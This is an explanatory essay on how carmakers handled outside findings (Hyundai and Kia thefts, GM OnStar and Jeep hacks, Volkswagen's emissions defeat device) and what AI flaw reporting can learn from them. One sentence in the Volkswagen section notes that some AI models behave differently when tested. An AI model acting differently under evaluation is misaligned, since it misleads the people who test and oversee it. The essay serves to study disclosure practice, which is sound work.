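# How manufacturers responded to outside safety findings, and what AI flaw reporting can learn

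## What is an outside safety finding, and what can a manufacturer do with it?

An outside safety finding is evidence of a hazard in a product from someone the manufacturer does not direct. Cars, medical devices and aircraft all depend on software, and researchers, pilots, hospital physicists and regulators have repeatedly told manufacturers that some of it was dangerous. Some manufacturers repaired the product, while others denied the problem, sued the finder or changed the software without telling anyone. Developers of AI models now receive similar reports about AI flaws. An AI flaw is any condition or behaviour of an AI system that violates a stated or implied safety or security policy, such as leaking private data or giving dangerous medical advice.

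Independence from the manufacturer is a matter of degree. In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel distinguish between testing by a company's own staff, by contractors, and by people who have no contract with the company, and they see grey areas throughout. A bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reports within a stated scope, seems to be one of those grey areas because the company decides what it will pay for but does not direct the search.

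### A car that starts without its key

For years Hyundai and Kia sold many cars in the United States without an engine immobiliser, an electronic device that stops the engine from starting without the right key. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), which analyses American insurers' claims, reported in *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) that immobilisers were standard on only 26% of the two companies' 2015 model lines, compared with 96% for all other makers combined. Social media videos showed people how to steal the cars, and theft claims rose from 2021 onwards.

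The missing immobiliser was a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker can use to make a system do what it should not. An incident is an event in which harm has already happened, such as a crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car regulator, sets vehicle safety standards and can require recalls. When the companies released a remedy in February 2023, NHTSA's *Hyundai and Kia Launch Service Campaign to Prevent Theft* attributed at least 14 crashes and eight deaths to the social media craze.

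A safety defect is a fault that creates an unreasonable risk of injury, whether or not anyone attacks the product, and it can trigger legal duties. The examples in NHTSA's *Motor Vehicle Safety Defects and Recalls* include accelerators that stick, wheels that crack and wiring that starts fires. In guidance on automated safety technology, NHTSA (2016) took the view that once the root cause of a software hazard is known, the defect exists even if nothing has yet failed on the road.

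Eighteen attorneys general asked NHTSA to recall Hyundai and Kia cars that lacked immobilisers, and in June 2023 the agency refused. According to Top Class Actions' (2023) summary of its letter, federal rules did not require immobilisers, and NHTSA did not consider criminal acts when deciding whether a recall was necessary. The refusal fits poorly with the 2016 guidance, in which the agency treated vulnerabilities in automated safety technology as safety defects whenever they pose an unreasonable risk. It did not strictly contradict that guidance, because an ignition lock is not automated safety technology and NHTSA had put off its detailed advice on cybersecurity. Because the agency did not class the missing immobiliser as a safety defect, Hyundai and Kia faced no recall order.

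People in different fields also use these words differently. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a common system for AI flaw reports, defines a hazard as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident. It defines "vulnerability" the same way, adding only that security professionals use the word for software threats. The narrower sense of "vulnerability", which requires an attacker, distinguishes a car that is easy to steal from one whose accelerator sticks.

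### Who the outsiders are

What outsiders can report depends on what they can see. Short sellers, one of the groups discussed below, are investors who profit when a company's share price falls.

| Finder | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | A product they can buy, take apart and test for months | Source code, the maker's own test results, failure rates in the field |
| Security firms | Similar weaknesses across many makers' products | Design records, and how the maker weighed the risk |
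| Users | Failures in daily use, in conditions no test covered | The cause, and whether other owners have the same trouble |
| Regulators | Complaints from many users, and data they request from the maker | Faults that nobody has reported to them |
| Accident investigators | One event in great depth, from wreckage, recordings and witnesses | Hazards that have not yet caused an accident |
| Short sellers | Whatever money can buy, such as private tests or interviews with former staff | Most internal records |

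A short seller's evidence may be sound, but readers have to allow for the short seller's financial interest in making the flaw look as bad as possible. One owner's report of a stalled engine proves little by itself, so NHTSA pools owners' complaints in a public database and compares their number and severity with the number of vehicles on the road. If it opens an investigation, it also obtains the manufacturer's records of crashes, warranty claims and parts sales.

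Three other regulators do comparable work. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft and can issue airworthiness directives, binding orders to inspect or correct aircraft of a given type. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) does the same for the EU.

### From private report to publication

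Coordinated disclosure means telling the maker first and publishing after a fix or an agreed date. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated such cases since 1988, according to the *CERT Guide to CVD*. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* gives the usual order:

1. A finder discovers the weakness and writes a report.
2. The finder sends the report privately to the maker, or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC if necessary.
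3. The maker checks that the report is accurate and ranks it against the others in the queue.
4. The maker develops and tests a remedy, and the person who reported the weakness confirms that it works.
5. The maker, the finder or a coordinator publishes the weakness together with the remedy.
6. Whoever runs the product installs the remedy.

A maker could stay at the fourth step forever, so many finders set a disclosure deadline, after which they publish whether or not a fix exists. Since 2021, Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, had given makers 90 days to fix a flaw and users another 30 to install the fix. In November 2026, *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026) replaced this with a flat 90 days from the report, falling to 60 in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. Anthropic, an AI company that reports vulnerabilities in other people's software, is also shortening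 its deadline. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts it from 90 days to 30 for serious vulnerabilities and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. If a maintainer does not answer, Anthropic will aim to turn to an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30.

Both organisations' main reason is that AI models have made it more likely that someone else, possibly hostile, will find the same bug during the wait. Silvanovich adds that attackers can now work out a weakness from its patch almost at once, so the extra 30 days of secrecy no longer protected users.

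Makers objected that a harsh deadline would make them fix bugs reported under it before worse ones, and that companies unable to meet it might stop trying. Project Zero shortened its deadline in stages partly because of these objections. The new periods also suit software that a maker can update over a network. Anthropic accepts that flaws in critical infrastructure may take longer to fix and will agree separate timetables for them. A remedy that requires a visit to a car dealer would also be hard to complete within 30 days.

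Some finders publish everything at once, with little or no warning to the maker. According to CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices*, this lets users protect themselves and demand action, and lets other researchers reproduce the result. But it also tells attackers about the weakness before a remedy exists. The theft videos had much the same effect on Hyundai and Kia owners, although they weren't posted as warnings.

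Makers may also want to keep a finding secret to avoid bad press, and some finders stay silent in the hope that no attacker will notice the weakness, which becomes less likely as rediscovery becomes more common. CERT/CC generally favours publication but allows exceptions. Its *Public Awareness* accepts that finders may withhold a report when an attack could endanger lives, until enough of the vulnerable products have been patched or retired, provided there is no sign that attackers know about the weakness.

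### What the manufacturer can do

A company that receives a finding has six main responses open to it, and it can combine them.

- Denial: the company disputes that the hazard exists, or that it is as serious as the finder claims.
- Legal action: the company sues or threatens the finder, or asks a court to stop publication.
- Quiet patch: the company releases a correction without telling users or regulators that a hazard existed.
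- Public patch: the company announces the hazard and offers a correction, outside any formal recall.
- Recall: the company runs a formal campaign, recorded with a regulator, to repair, replace or withdraw products in use. A vulnerability can lead to one, as with the Jeep that two researchers took over remotely in 2015.
- Redesign: the company changes the products it has yet to build.

Hyundai and Kia went through several of these in a single case. In February 2023 they offered a public patch for 3.8 million Hyundais and 4.5 million Kias, free software that lets the engine start only with the key in the ignition. They ran it as a service campaign, and Fortune (2023) pointed out that a recall would have brought reporting requirements and close monitoring by NHTSA.

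The companies called the update effective, but the states alleged that thieves could easily bypass it and had done so (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Settlement with Hyundai and Kia*). In December 2025 the companies settled with 35 attorneys general. They agreed to offer metal protectors for the ignition cylinders of about 7 million vehicles (Insurance Journal, 2025) and to put immobilisers in every future car for the US market. The immobiliser promise required little change, since immobilisers had been standard on all their models since 2023 (IIHS, *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles*, 2024).

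### When a fix is genuine

A genuine fix removes or reliably blocks the hazard, reaches the products in use, and still works when outsiders test it. The Hyundai and Kia software shows why a fix needs all three.

The update blocked the hazard only some of the time. The protection switches on when the driver locks the car with the key fob, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) observed that many people use the switch on the door instead. Some versions of the cars had no alarm system and could not take the update.

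Many eligible cars also lacked the software. By December 2024, nearly two years after the launch, 41% of the eligible Hyundais in HLDI's database had it. The companies reported a higher figure, about 60% of eligible vehicles by July 2024, but even that would leave more than three million cars without the software.

The evidence from outside testing is mixed, and I would call the software a useful but partial remedy. HLDI compared insurance claims for 2023 and 2024 and found that theft claims were 46% less frequent for cars with the update than for cars without it, and thefts of the whole car were 52% less frequent. Vandalism claims were 50% more frequent, perhaps because thieves broke in and then failed to start the engine. HLDI adjusted for model, location, the driver's age and other factors. But owners who make a dealer appointment for anti-theft software may also be more careful about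 where they park, so the update may not account for the whole gap. OPB's *Hyundai and Kia agree to repair millions of vehicles* (2025) reports that officials at the press conference on the settlement were joined by a man whose car had been stolen nine times, seven of them after a software fix. His case doesn't show how often the update failed, but it suggests that the update did not reliably prevent theft.

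Finder and maker can disagree about all this even when both act in good faith. Project Zero often exchanges several messages with a company before they agree that a bug is fixed, especially where the code is not public. Silvanovich has now removed that judgement from the publication rule, though the team will still track fixes. OpenAI has proposed a more demanding check for critical vulnerabilities in widely used software. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the people preparing a patch would use frontier AI models to look for ways around it and for related bugs. This would guard against a patch that stops little more than the finder's exact demonstration.

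None of these tests depends on whether the company told its users. An unannounced patch can be a real fix, most plausibly when the manufacturer installs it on its own servers. Secrecy is a problem when users have to install the patch themselves, because people put off updates that come with no stated reason. CERT/CC warns that silent fixes are far less likely to be widely deployed.

### The cases nobody hears about

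If a hospital physicist phones a manufacturer about a wrong dose calculation and receives corrected software a month later, nobody outside the two organisations may ever learn of it. Lawsuits leave court papers and contested recalls leave press coverage, so the public record overrepresents conflict. CERT/CC similarly notes that data are scarce on how findings turn out when everyone involved keeps them private, because the vulnerabilities are "by definition hidden from public view".

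According to NHTSA, manufacturers make most car recall decisions voluntarily, before the agency gets involved. This suggests that hazards are usually repaired without a public fight. But many of these recalls start from the companies' own tests, so they are weak evidence of how manufacturers treat outsiders.

The missing cases may also include failures, since a finder who signs a non-disclosure agreement and then watches the maker do nothing leaves no record either. Even finders with a publication policy sometimes miss their own deadlines. In November 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that some serious vulnerabilities had passed its 90-day deadline without publication, and gave the maintainers 30 more days. Project Zero's new rule should produce a fairer sample, because the team will publish nearly every report on schedule however the maker behaves, but the sample will cover only the software the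 team chooses to examine. We can learn from the famous cases how a particular finding led to a repair or failed to, but not how often manufacturers act on outside findings.

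## How did carmakers respond to researchers who hacked their cars?

In 2010, academics in San Diego and Seattle privately told General Motors (GM) that they could take control of one of its cars. GM took almost five years to protect the vehicles already on the road. In July 2015, two security researchers took over a moving Jeep in front of a magazine journalist, and its maker, Fiat Chrysler, announced a recall three days after the article appeared. The cases are comparable because both attacks could reach a car over the mobile phone network, but publicity was not the only difference between them.

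### General Motors and the unnamed Impala

The project began with an advertisement for OnStar, the GM service that connects a car to the company by mobile phone for services such as crash reports and theft tracking. Stefan Savage of the University of California San Diego and Tadayoshi Kohno of the University of Washington suspected an attacker could use the same connection. According to UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Honored for Their Work Discovering That Cars Are Vulnerable* (2021), each university bought a Chevrolet Impala to find out.

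The small computers that run a car's brakes, engine, locks and radio exchange messages over shared wiring, usually a controller area network, or CAN bus. The researchers first plugged into this wiring and sent random messages to the brake controller until they found a test mode. In that mode they could release the pressure so that the brakes failed, or hold it so that the brakes slammed on. They published these results in 2010, and critics replied that anyone with that much access to a car could simply cut the brake lines.

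A year later the team hacked the car without touching it. In *Comprehensive Experimental Analyses of Automotive Attack Surfaces*, Checkoway, McCoy and colleagues describe several routes, including a doctored song on a CD, the Bluetooth link for hands-free calls and the diagnostic equipment in a repair shop. In the most alarming attack, they phoned the car's number and played an audio signal that overflowed the memory of the OnStar computer, which then ran their code and passed their messages to the CAN bus. They used this access to unlock the doors, start the engine and release the gear lever so that an accomplice could drive away. They could also listen to conversations in the cabin. Karl Koscher, who helped develop the attack, said the team controlled everything except the steering, according to WDBO's *GM took 5 years to fix a full takeover of millions*.

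The team told GM and NHTSA privately and left the make and model out of both papers. Softpedia (2015) reports that Koscher thought at the time that the industry was not ready to produce a quick fix. The team also saw the problem as industry-wide, as Kohno recalled in UC San Diego's *Computer Scientists Win Test of Time Award* (2020). As late as 2015, fellow specialists still mistakenly believed the car was a Chevrolet Malibu.

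GM's engineers were puzzled. Savage recalls them saying there was no way to make the brake controller turn off the brakes. He thinks knowing how the system was supposed to work hampered them, while his team knew only what the car did. Checkoway and colleagues also point to a structural cause. Carmakers bought components complete with software, often without the source code. Nearly all the weaknesses lay where one company's code met another's, so a supplier could test its own part thoroughly and still miss them.

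GM corrected the fault in later versions of OnStar, but not in older units already on the road. In 2011 it worked with Verizon, its mobile network, to try to stop OnStar computers from connecting to any internet server except GM's own. Had the block worked, an attacker could presumably still have made the call, but would have struggled to control the car afterwards. It failed because of technical problems between Verizon's network and the OnStar computers.

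GM's successful repair was an over-the-air update, which it sent to millions of vehicles between November 2014 and early 2015. This surprised the researchers, who had assumed that each car would have to go to a dealer. GM sent the patch quietly, and *Wired* magazine published the full story only in September 2015.

Jeff Massimilla, GM's head of product cybersecurity, explained the delay by saying that five years earlier the organisation "was not structured optimally" to deal with the problem. He added that GM had to find a way to update a system that was not necessarily designed to be updated. Savage largely accepted this. He thought GM and its competitors lacked capabilities that makers of desktop software took for granted.

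GM's explanation accounts for its slow start better than for the timing of the repair. emptywheel's *Another Reason GM May Have Come Around to CISA* points out that by November 2014 GM was in the middle of mass recalls over ignition switches, a deadly fault that it had also been slow to fix. The researchers were also about to appear on the television programme *60 Minutes* to demonstrate their attack. They covered the Impala's logos with masking tape, but a car blog recognised the car anyway. GM may have found its update method only when it had a strong reason to look for one, though nothing on the record proves this.

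### Fiat Chrysler and the Jeep

Fiat Chrysler knew about the weakness well before the Jeep hack became famous. In January 2014 a penetration test, in which specialists attack a system to find its faults, showed that the radio in some models had a communications port that was left open by mistake and accepted commands from anyone. FCA US, the company's American arm, told NHTSA in a chronology that the radio's supplier started work on improvements at once (FCA US, 2015). Newly built cars got the improvements from July 2014, but owners of older cars had to wait another year.

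Before they hacked the Jeep, Charlie Miller, then at Twitter, and Chris Valasek of the security firm IOActive hacked a Ford and a Toyota through a cable. Carmakers dismissed the result because it required physical access, and Toyota said it was focused on stopping remote attacks. The pair compared the designs of many cars and bought a 2014 Jeep Cherokee, partly because its radio was connected to both of the car's CAN buses and partly because they could afford it.

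Their attack, which Valasek and Miller (2015), in *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, set out in over 80 pages, had four main steps:

1. Find the car's address on the network of Sprint, the mobile carrier that Fiat Chrysler used.
2. Send commands to the open port and take over the radio's main computer.
3. Use that computer to rewrite the software on a second chip, which stood between the radio and the CAN buses.
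4. Send messages through that chip to the brakes, steering, engine or locks.

Some of the most dangerous commands worked only at low speed, because the car's computers ignored diagnostic messages at higher speeds. But the two researchers could still disable the transmission on a motorway.

The researchers reported the problem to Fiat Chrysler in stages. In October 2014 they disclosed that a service on the radio was exposed and vulnerable. In March 2015 they explained that they could reprogram the second chip and said they would present their findings at two security conferences in August, which gave the company about five months before the findings became public. In May they added that the attack worked over the mobile network as well as Wi-Fi.

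The rest happened within eleven days in July 2015:

- July 14: A committee at Fiat Chrysler approved a free software update and letters to owners.
- July 15: The company told NHTSA about its plan in a conference call.
- July 16: It released the update, which owners could copy to a USB stick and install themselves or have a dealer install. Levin (2015), in *More disturbing details about the Jeep hack*, notes that it did not tell owners that anyone had taken control of a Jeep.
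- July 20: NHTSA received the researchers' paper.
- July 21: *Wired* published Andy Greenberg's account of driving the Jeep on Interstate 64 while Miller and Valasek disabled its transmission from a distance. On the same day NHTSA asked Fiat Chrysler to turn its update into a safety recall.
- July 22 and 23: Sprint tested a block on the open port in one market and then applied it nationwide. Owners had to do nothing.
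- July 23: The committee decided that the vulnerability was not a legal defect, and that the company would hold a recall anyway.
- July 24: Fiat Chrysler announced the recall, and NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

FCA US's *Statement* (2015) said that "No defect has been found" and called unauthorised remote manipulation "criminal action". The company did not sue, unlike Volkswagen, which two years earlier had obtained an injunction over a paper on car keys. FCA US repeated its denial in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461* (2015), which lists 1,416,376 vehicles and gives the estimated percentage with the defect as zero.

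Fiat Chrysler had a legal reason to avoid the word "defect". American law gives a carmaker five days to notify NHTSA once it finds a safety defect, and Claims Journal's *Fiat Chrysler Didn’t Notify Regulators About Hack Risk for 18 Months* (2015) counted the delay from the January 2014 test. A spokesman replied that nobody at the company knew the precise method until July 2015. This is a weak defence because, although the full paper arrived in July, the researchers had told the company by May about the exposed service, the rewritable chip and the route in over the mobile network.

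The repair worked. Valasek and Miller's scan of the Jeep found eight open ports before the update and none afterwards, although they did not study the patch in depth. Sprint's block forced attackers to come within short range even of cars without the update. NHTSA's closing summary, *Chrysler Defect Investigation RQ15004*, refers to outside testing that found further vulnerabilities, which Sprint or Fiat Chrysler then closed. The agency also reviewed 30 reports of possible hacking, 26 of which owners had made after the *Wired* article, and could not confirm any. According to a second chronology from FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler found in August that it had missed 7,810 Jeep Renegades with the same radio, and it recalled those too.

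The remedy also reached nearly everyone. Fiat Chrysler posted USB drives to owners, and FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) shows the recall 38% complete in October 2015, 68% in January 2016 and 99% in July 2017. Hyundai offered its anti-theft software without a recall, and after nearly two years it had reached only 41% of eligible cars in the insurers' data. The gap is large, though the figures are not strictly comparable, because Fiat Chrysler's are its own count and include cars that turned out not to need the repair.

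### Why was Fiat Chrysler faster?

| | GM OnStar | Fiat Chrysler Jeep |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers tell the company | Spring 2010 | October 2014 |
| Working repair for cars in use | November 2014 to early 2015 | July 2015 |
| Time between the two | Nearly five years | Nine months |
| Make of car in the researchers' publications | Withheld | Named |
| NHTSA's part | Received a private report | Requested a recall and checked the remedy |
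| Delivery | Silent over-the-air update | Network block, USB drives and dealers |

The obvious explanation is publicity. The day after the *Wired* article, Insurance Journal's *Staged Hacking Shows Vulnerability of Connected Vehicles* (2015) observed that the academics had put less pressure on the industry by withholding their method and the manufacturer's name. NHTSA's behaviour supports this explanation, because the agency knew about the GM attack for years without a recall but requested one from Fiat Chrysler on the day the Jeep story was published. It had received the researchers' paper only the day before, so the technical detail may have mattered too.

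But Fiat Chrysler released the optional update five days before the article appeared, so the article cannot explain it. The company said that it contacted NHTSA after the researchers told it they planned to publish. The approaching conference talk therefore probably prompted the update, and the article and NHTSA's request then turned it into a recall.

Another possibility is that carmakers had had five more years to prepare. GM did improve. In July 2015 the hacker Samy Kamkar showed that he could intercept the OnStar phone app. GM learned of it on July 29 and had patched its server by the next morning. But that flaw was in the app, not the vehicles, so it was much easier to fix (Fortune, 2015). The industry as a whole was still badly prepared. Claims Journal cites a Senate report that found only two of 16 carmakers could detect and respond to a hacking attack. Fiat Chrysler had known about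 the open port for 18 months before it offered owners of older cars anything, so it seems unlikely that better preparation made it fast.

The ability to update cars remotely does not explain the difference either. GM eventually repaired its cars over the air but took almost five years, while Fiat Chrysler had to rely on USB sticks and dealers. Remote updates do speed up delivery once a company has decided to act. Michigan Public (2015) reports that when two researchers emailed Tesla about bugs in the Model S in 2015, Tesla invited them to a meeting and then sent a patch to every Model S over the air.

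The Jeep was also easier to protect, which probably explains a good part of the gap. Sprint could shut one port nationwide in two days. The attack on the Impala began with an ordinary voice call, and GM had tried and failed to block it on the network.

Fiat Chrysler was also in a poor position to argue with its regulator, and a carmaker with a better record might have resisted longer. On July 2, 2015, NHTSA had held a public hearing on the company's handling of 23 other recalls, which covered more than 11 million vehicles, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation. Days after the Jeep recall, the company agreed to a $105 million penalty for its failures in those earlier recalls.

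Two cases are too few to show how much of the speed came from publicity and how much from a regulator with this kind of leverage. Among the academics, Koscher came to believe that carmakers fix problems promptly only when researchers go public, and Savage said he would reconsider shielding GM. When Savage's team hacked a device that drivers plug into the dashboard for insurance in August 2015, they named every company involved.

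### Reporting channels and recent cases

GM opened a formal channel for researchers to report flaws in 2016. HackerOne's *How GM Works With Hackers to Enhance Their Security* says that more than 500 researchers have taken part, that GM has resolved more than 700 vulnerabilities, and that it later added private bug bounties and access to its laboratories. HackerOne runs the programme and sells such services. Its totals do not show how serious the flaws were or how long GM took to fix them.

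Fiat Chrysler started a bug bounty with the firm Bugcrowd. In 2016 Miller and Valasek showed another attack on the Jeep, this time through a physical connection. The company told SecurityWeek that the work would have qualified for a reward if the pair had not gone public. Under these terms, researchers get a way to report flaws and some money, but they give up control over publication. Their power to publish had moved Fiat Chrysler to act in 2015. A rule like this is reasonable if the company repairs reported flaws promptly, but it leaves researchers with little recourse if the company does not.

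More recent findings have often concerned carmakers' websites. *Hacking Kia* (2024), by Sam Curry and three colleagues, describes how weaknesses in Kia's dealer systems let the researchers take over a car in about 30 seconds using only its licence plate. They could register themselves as a hidden second user, then locate the car, unlock it and start its engine. They reported the weaknesses in June 2024, Kia had fixed them by mid-August, and the researchers published in late September.

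Subaru responded much more quickly. In November 2024, Curry and Shubham Shah got into a website for Subaru staff by resetting an employee's password. From there they could unlock and start customers' cars and see where each had been over the previous year. Subaru fixed the flaw within 24 hours of their report, according to Curry's *Hacking Subaru* (2025).

Kia and Subaru responded far faster than GM did in 2010, and both acted before any public pressure. But they only had to change software on their own servers, as GM did with its phone app in 2015, so neither case shows how fast a carmaker would now repair a fault inside millions of vehicles.

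### Did the repairs reach the design?

The attackers entered the Jeep through the open port and reached the brakes through the second chip, which accepted new software without checking its source. Digital signatures on the code would have blocked this step by letting the chip reject software from an unknown source. In *Lessons Learned from Hacking a Car* (2019), Miller doubts that he and Valasek would have continued past the radio if the chip had checked. The car also could not detect attacks. The pair attacked their own Jeep hundreds of times, and it never alerted Fiat Chrysler.

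Fiat Chrysler's patch and Sprint's block closed the route the researchers had used to get in. In their public accounts of the remedy, neither company mentioned a signature check on the second chip or any means of detecting intruders. In September 2015 NHTSA sent Fiat Chrysler a detailed questionnaire on how it considered security during development and how the radio verified that new software came from an authorised source (NHTSA (2015)). But the agency's closing summary dealt mainly with whether the known vulnerabilities were gone. The recall fixed the hazard that the researchers had reported, though there is little evidence that it changed the design that had made the hazard so serious.

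Other manufacturers had shown that a safer layout was possible. NHTSA also examined similar Harman radios in Audi, Bentley and Volkswagen cars and took no action. *Queries Closed Into Chrysler and Harman Radio Hacking* reports that Audi kept its wireless services on separate hardware and put a gateway between different parts of the vehicle's network. A gateway alone is not enough, since the Jeep was hacked even though its second chip was a kind of gateway. Tesla learned the same lesson in 2016, when Keen Security Lab, a Chinese research group, reprogrammed the gateway in a Model S. Tesla then added code signing, which fixed the underlying weakness that had made the bug dangerous.

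GM made its deeper changes to the organisation, appointing a vice president of product security to lead a new division. The industry's standards body also issued its first cybersecurity standards for cars. Changes to the vehicles took longer. In 2020, ten years after the first paper, Koscher said that platforms built with lessons from the work were "just now rolling off the assembly line". Carmakers use a design for years, so even a company that accepts a finding at once may need most of a decade to apply it to every model.

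The web findings suggest that a repair can also be too narrow when nothing has to be manufactured. In January 2023, Curry and others published flaws in the online systems of more than a dozen carmakers, including Kia. Kia fixed those flaws, but the researchers reported another way to take over its cars the following year. Subaru fixed its password flaw, but its staff website still gave employees wide access to customers' cars and their movements.

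Outsiders can rarely tell which manufacturers have done more to secure their cars. Miller asked carmakers to publish how many of their control units check new code, how many cars separate the radio from the steering, and how many can detect strange messages on the CAN bus. In 2019 he wrote that outside researchers had no such data and that the manufacturers probably did not share it even with each other.

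## Why did Volkswagen deny its diesel emissions for more than a year?

In spring 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that two diesel cars, both Volkswagens, gave off far more pollution on the road than in the laboratory. Volkswagen's engine developers knew why, because they had written software to cheat the official test. The company still gave American regulators false explanations until September 2015. Telling the truth would have meant confessing to a crime and losing permission to sell the cars, and the company faced few consequences for its false explanations until the regulators threatened to keep the next year's models off the market.

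### How the software cheated

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that contribute to smog and fine particles. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cut the permitted amount of NOx by more than 90% for cars from the 2007 model year onwards. Yacobucci (2015) explained to Congress in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"* that the limit was hard to meet because engine settings that lower NOx tend to produce more soot and use more fuel.

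Most of the evidence about Volkswagen's decisions comes from the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, whose statement of facts the company accepted as true in January 2017. In 2006 Volkswagen was designing a 2.0-litre diesel for the American market. Supervisors concluded that they could not meet the new emissions limit with a car that enough people would buy, so they had engineers build a defeat device in software. American law defines a defeat device as any part of a car's design that weakens its emission controls in normal driving, unless the maker can justify it, for instance as protection for the engine. Some engineers objected, but at a meeting in November 2006 a supervisor approved the software and told those present, in substance, not to get caught.

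An official test takes place on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. The driver follows a published schedule of speeds, and Volkswagen's software recognised those schedules. When the driving matched one, the car ran in a test mode that met the NOx limit. Otherwise it switched to a road mode with much weaker controls, and NOx emissions rose to as much as 35 times the limit.

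In 2012 parts began to fail in customers' cars, and Volkswagen engineers suspected that the device was keeping the cars in test mode on the road, which put too much stress on the exhaust system. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode, and they added a check on the steering wheel's angle to detect tests, because the wheel stays still on a dynamometer. A supervisor authorised this in April 2013. Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary, cheated differently with its larger 3.0-litre engine. On the road, its software injected less of the urea solution that removes NOx, so the car could have a smaller urea tank and go longer between services.

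### What the road study found

European scientists had already found that diesels on the road exceeded NOx limits by an average of four to seven times. According to a timeline by Thiruvengadam (2019), one of the researchers, the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to test cars built for the stricter American rules and show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. The researchers were not looking for fraud. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) later told a conference that the university had proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000.

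*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes tests on three cars, two of them Volkswagens. Two of the cars came from rental agencies and the third from a private owner. The researchers fitted each car with a portable system that measured its exhaust on the road, then drove five Californian routes covering a Los Angeles motorway, three city centres and a mountain road that climbed about 1,000 metres. They also drove one of the Volkswagens nearly 4,000 kilometres between Los Angeles and Seattle. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air regulator, let them test both Volkswagens in its laboratory.

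| Car | NOx on the five routes | NOx in CARB's laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a NOx trap | 15 to 35 times the limit | About half the limit |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | 5 to 20 times the limit | Just over a third of the limit |
| BMW with urea injection | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on the mountain road | Not tested |

Faulty instruments were an unlikely explanation, because the team had checked the portable system against the laboratory's equipment. The road tests also began with warm engines, which should have kept emissions down.

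But the results did not prove cheating. The BMW also exceeded the limit in the mountains, and the Volkswagen on the Seattle trip met it on flat stretches at a steady speed. Thompson and colleagues, who didn't name the manufacturers, discussed ordinary technical causes, such as the exhaust filter periodically burning off soot, and warned that their conclusions applied only to these three cars. So Volkswagen's excuses would have sounded plausible at first.

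Regulators had missed the discrepancy because they tested cars in the laboratory. Manufacturers ran most of the checks on cars already in use, and the EPA tested only a few dozen a year itself. American rules required road testing for heavy vehicles but not for cars. The EPA knew that companies cheated. It had been finding defeat devices since the 1970s and had accused Volkswagen of using them in 1973. More laboratory tests of the same kind would not have helped, because the cars would have passed them. Some AI models also behave differently when tested.

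### The company's excuses

Volkswagen employees learned of the results in March 2014. By late April a task force had briefed a supervisor on the per-car fines the company could face if regulators discovered the device. Supervisors decided to conceal the device while appearing to cooperate.

Most manufacturers that receive an outside finding first have to work out whether it is true. GM's engineers, for example, could not see how anyone could turn off the brakes. Volkswagen already knew the finding about its cars was true, so its delay is better evidence of what it takes to end a deliberate lie than of how long an honest company needs to understand a report.

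In October 2014, Volkswagen employees told CARB that driving patterns and technical problems explained the high readings. In December, the company announced a voluntary recall. Volkswagen's *Emissions Service Action* (2015) includes the letters it prepared for owners of 2012–2014 Passats, offering a free software update as part of its "ongoing commitment to our environment". In the California version, Volkswagen promised emissions "well beyond given government standards" and told owners to have the work done before they renewed their registration. In the Canadian letter, which followed Canadian environmental law, the company acknowledged a defect relating to an emission standard, but it did not use the word "defect" for the cars' emissions in the American letters.

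According to the Department of Justice, an update from around 2014 that Volkswagen presented as an improvement also contained the steering-wheel check, which made the cheating more precise. The statement of facts does not name the campaign, but the date and description fit the Passat recall. If they were the same, California's rules required owners to install the update that improved the defeat device.

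After the recall, CARB, working with the EPA, ran more tests of its own and asked increasingly specific questions. It was still discussing the discrepancy with Volkswagen in August 2015.

### What ended the denial

A carmaker needs a new certificate from the EPA for each model year, and a separate approval from CARB to sell in California. This gave the two agencies leverage that NHTSA lacks, because American carmakers certify for themselves that their cars meet NHTSA's safety standards. In summer 2015, the EPA and CARB threatened not to certify Volkswagen's 2016 diesels.

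The threat prompted senior people to ask for a briefing, which they received on July 27. On August 18 supervisors still approved a script that concealed the defeat device in a meeting with CARB, hoping to win approval for the 2016 cars. The next day an employee ignored the instructions and told CARB that some cars treated their emissions differently on a dynamometer. On September 3 a supervisor formally admitted the defeat device to both agencies, but falsely implied that he had not known about it before.

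Regulators' refusal to certify Volkswagen's 2016 models seems to have done more to end the denial than the published study. Volkswagen had withstood the study for well over a year, but it needed the approvals by a particular time, and excuses were no longer enough to get them. The final step still depended on one employee who disobeyed and spoke up. The public record does not explain why the employee did this, so the regulators' refusal may not have been the only reason.

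Publicity had little to do with Volkswagen's admission. Fiat Chrysler released its Jeep update as a conference talk approached, but Volkswagen faced no such date, and the study had not named its cars. The EPA made the case public on September 18, two weeks after the admission, with a notice of violation covering about 482,000 cars. Still, the regulators might never have asked the right questions without the study. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* credits the university and the ICCT with raising the concerns that led to the investigation.

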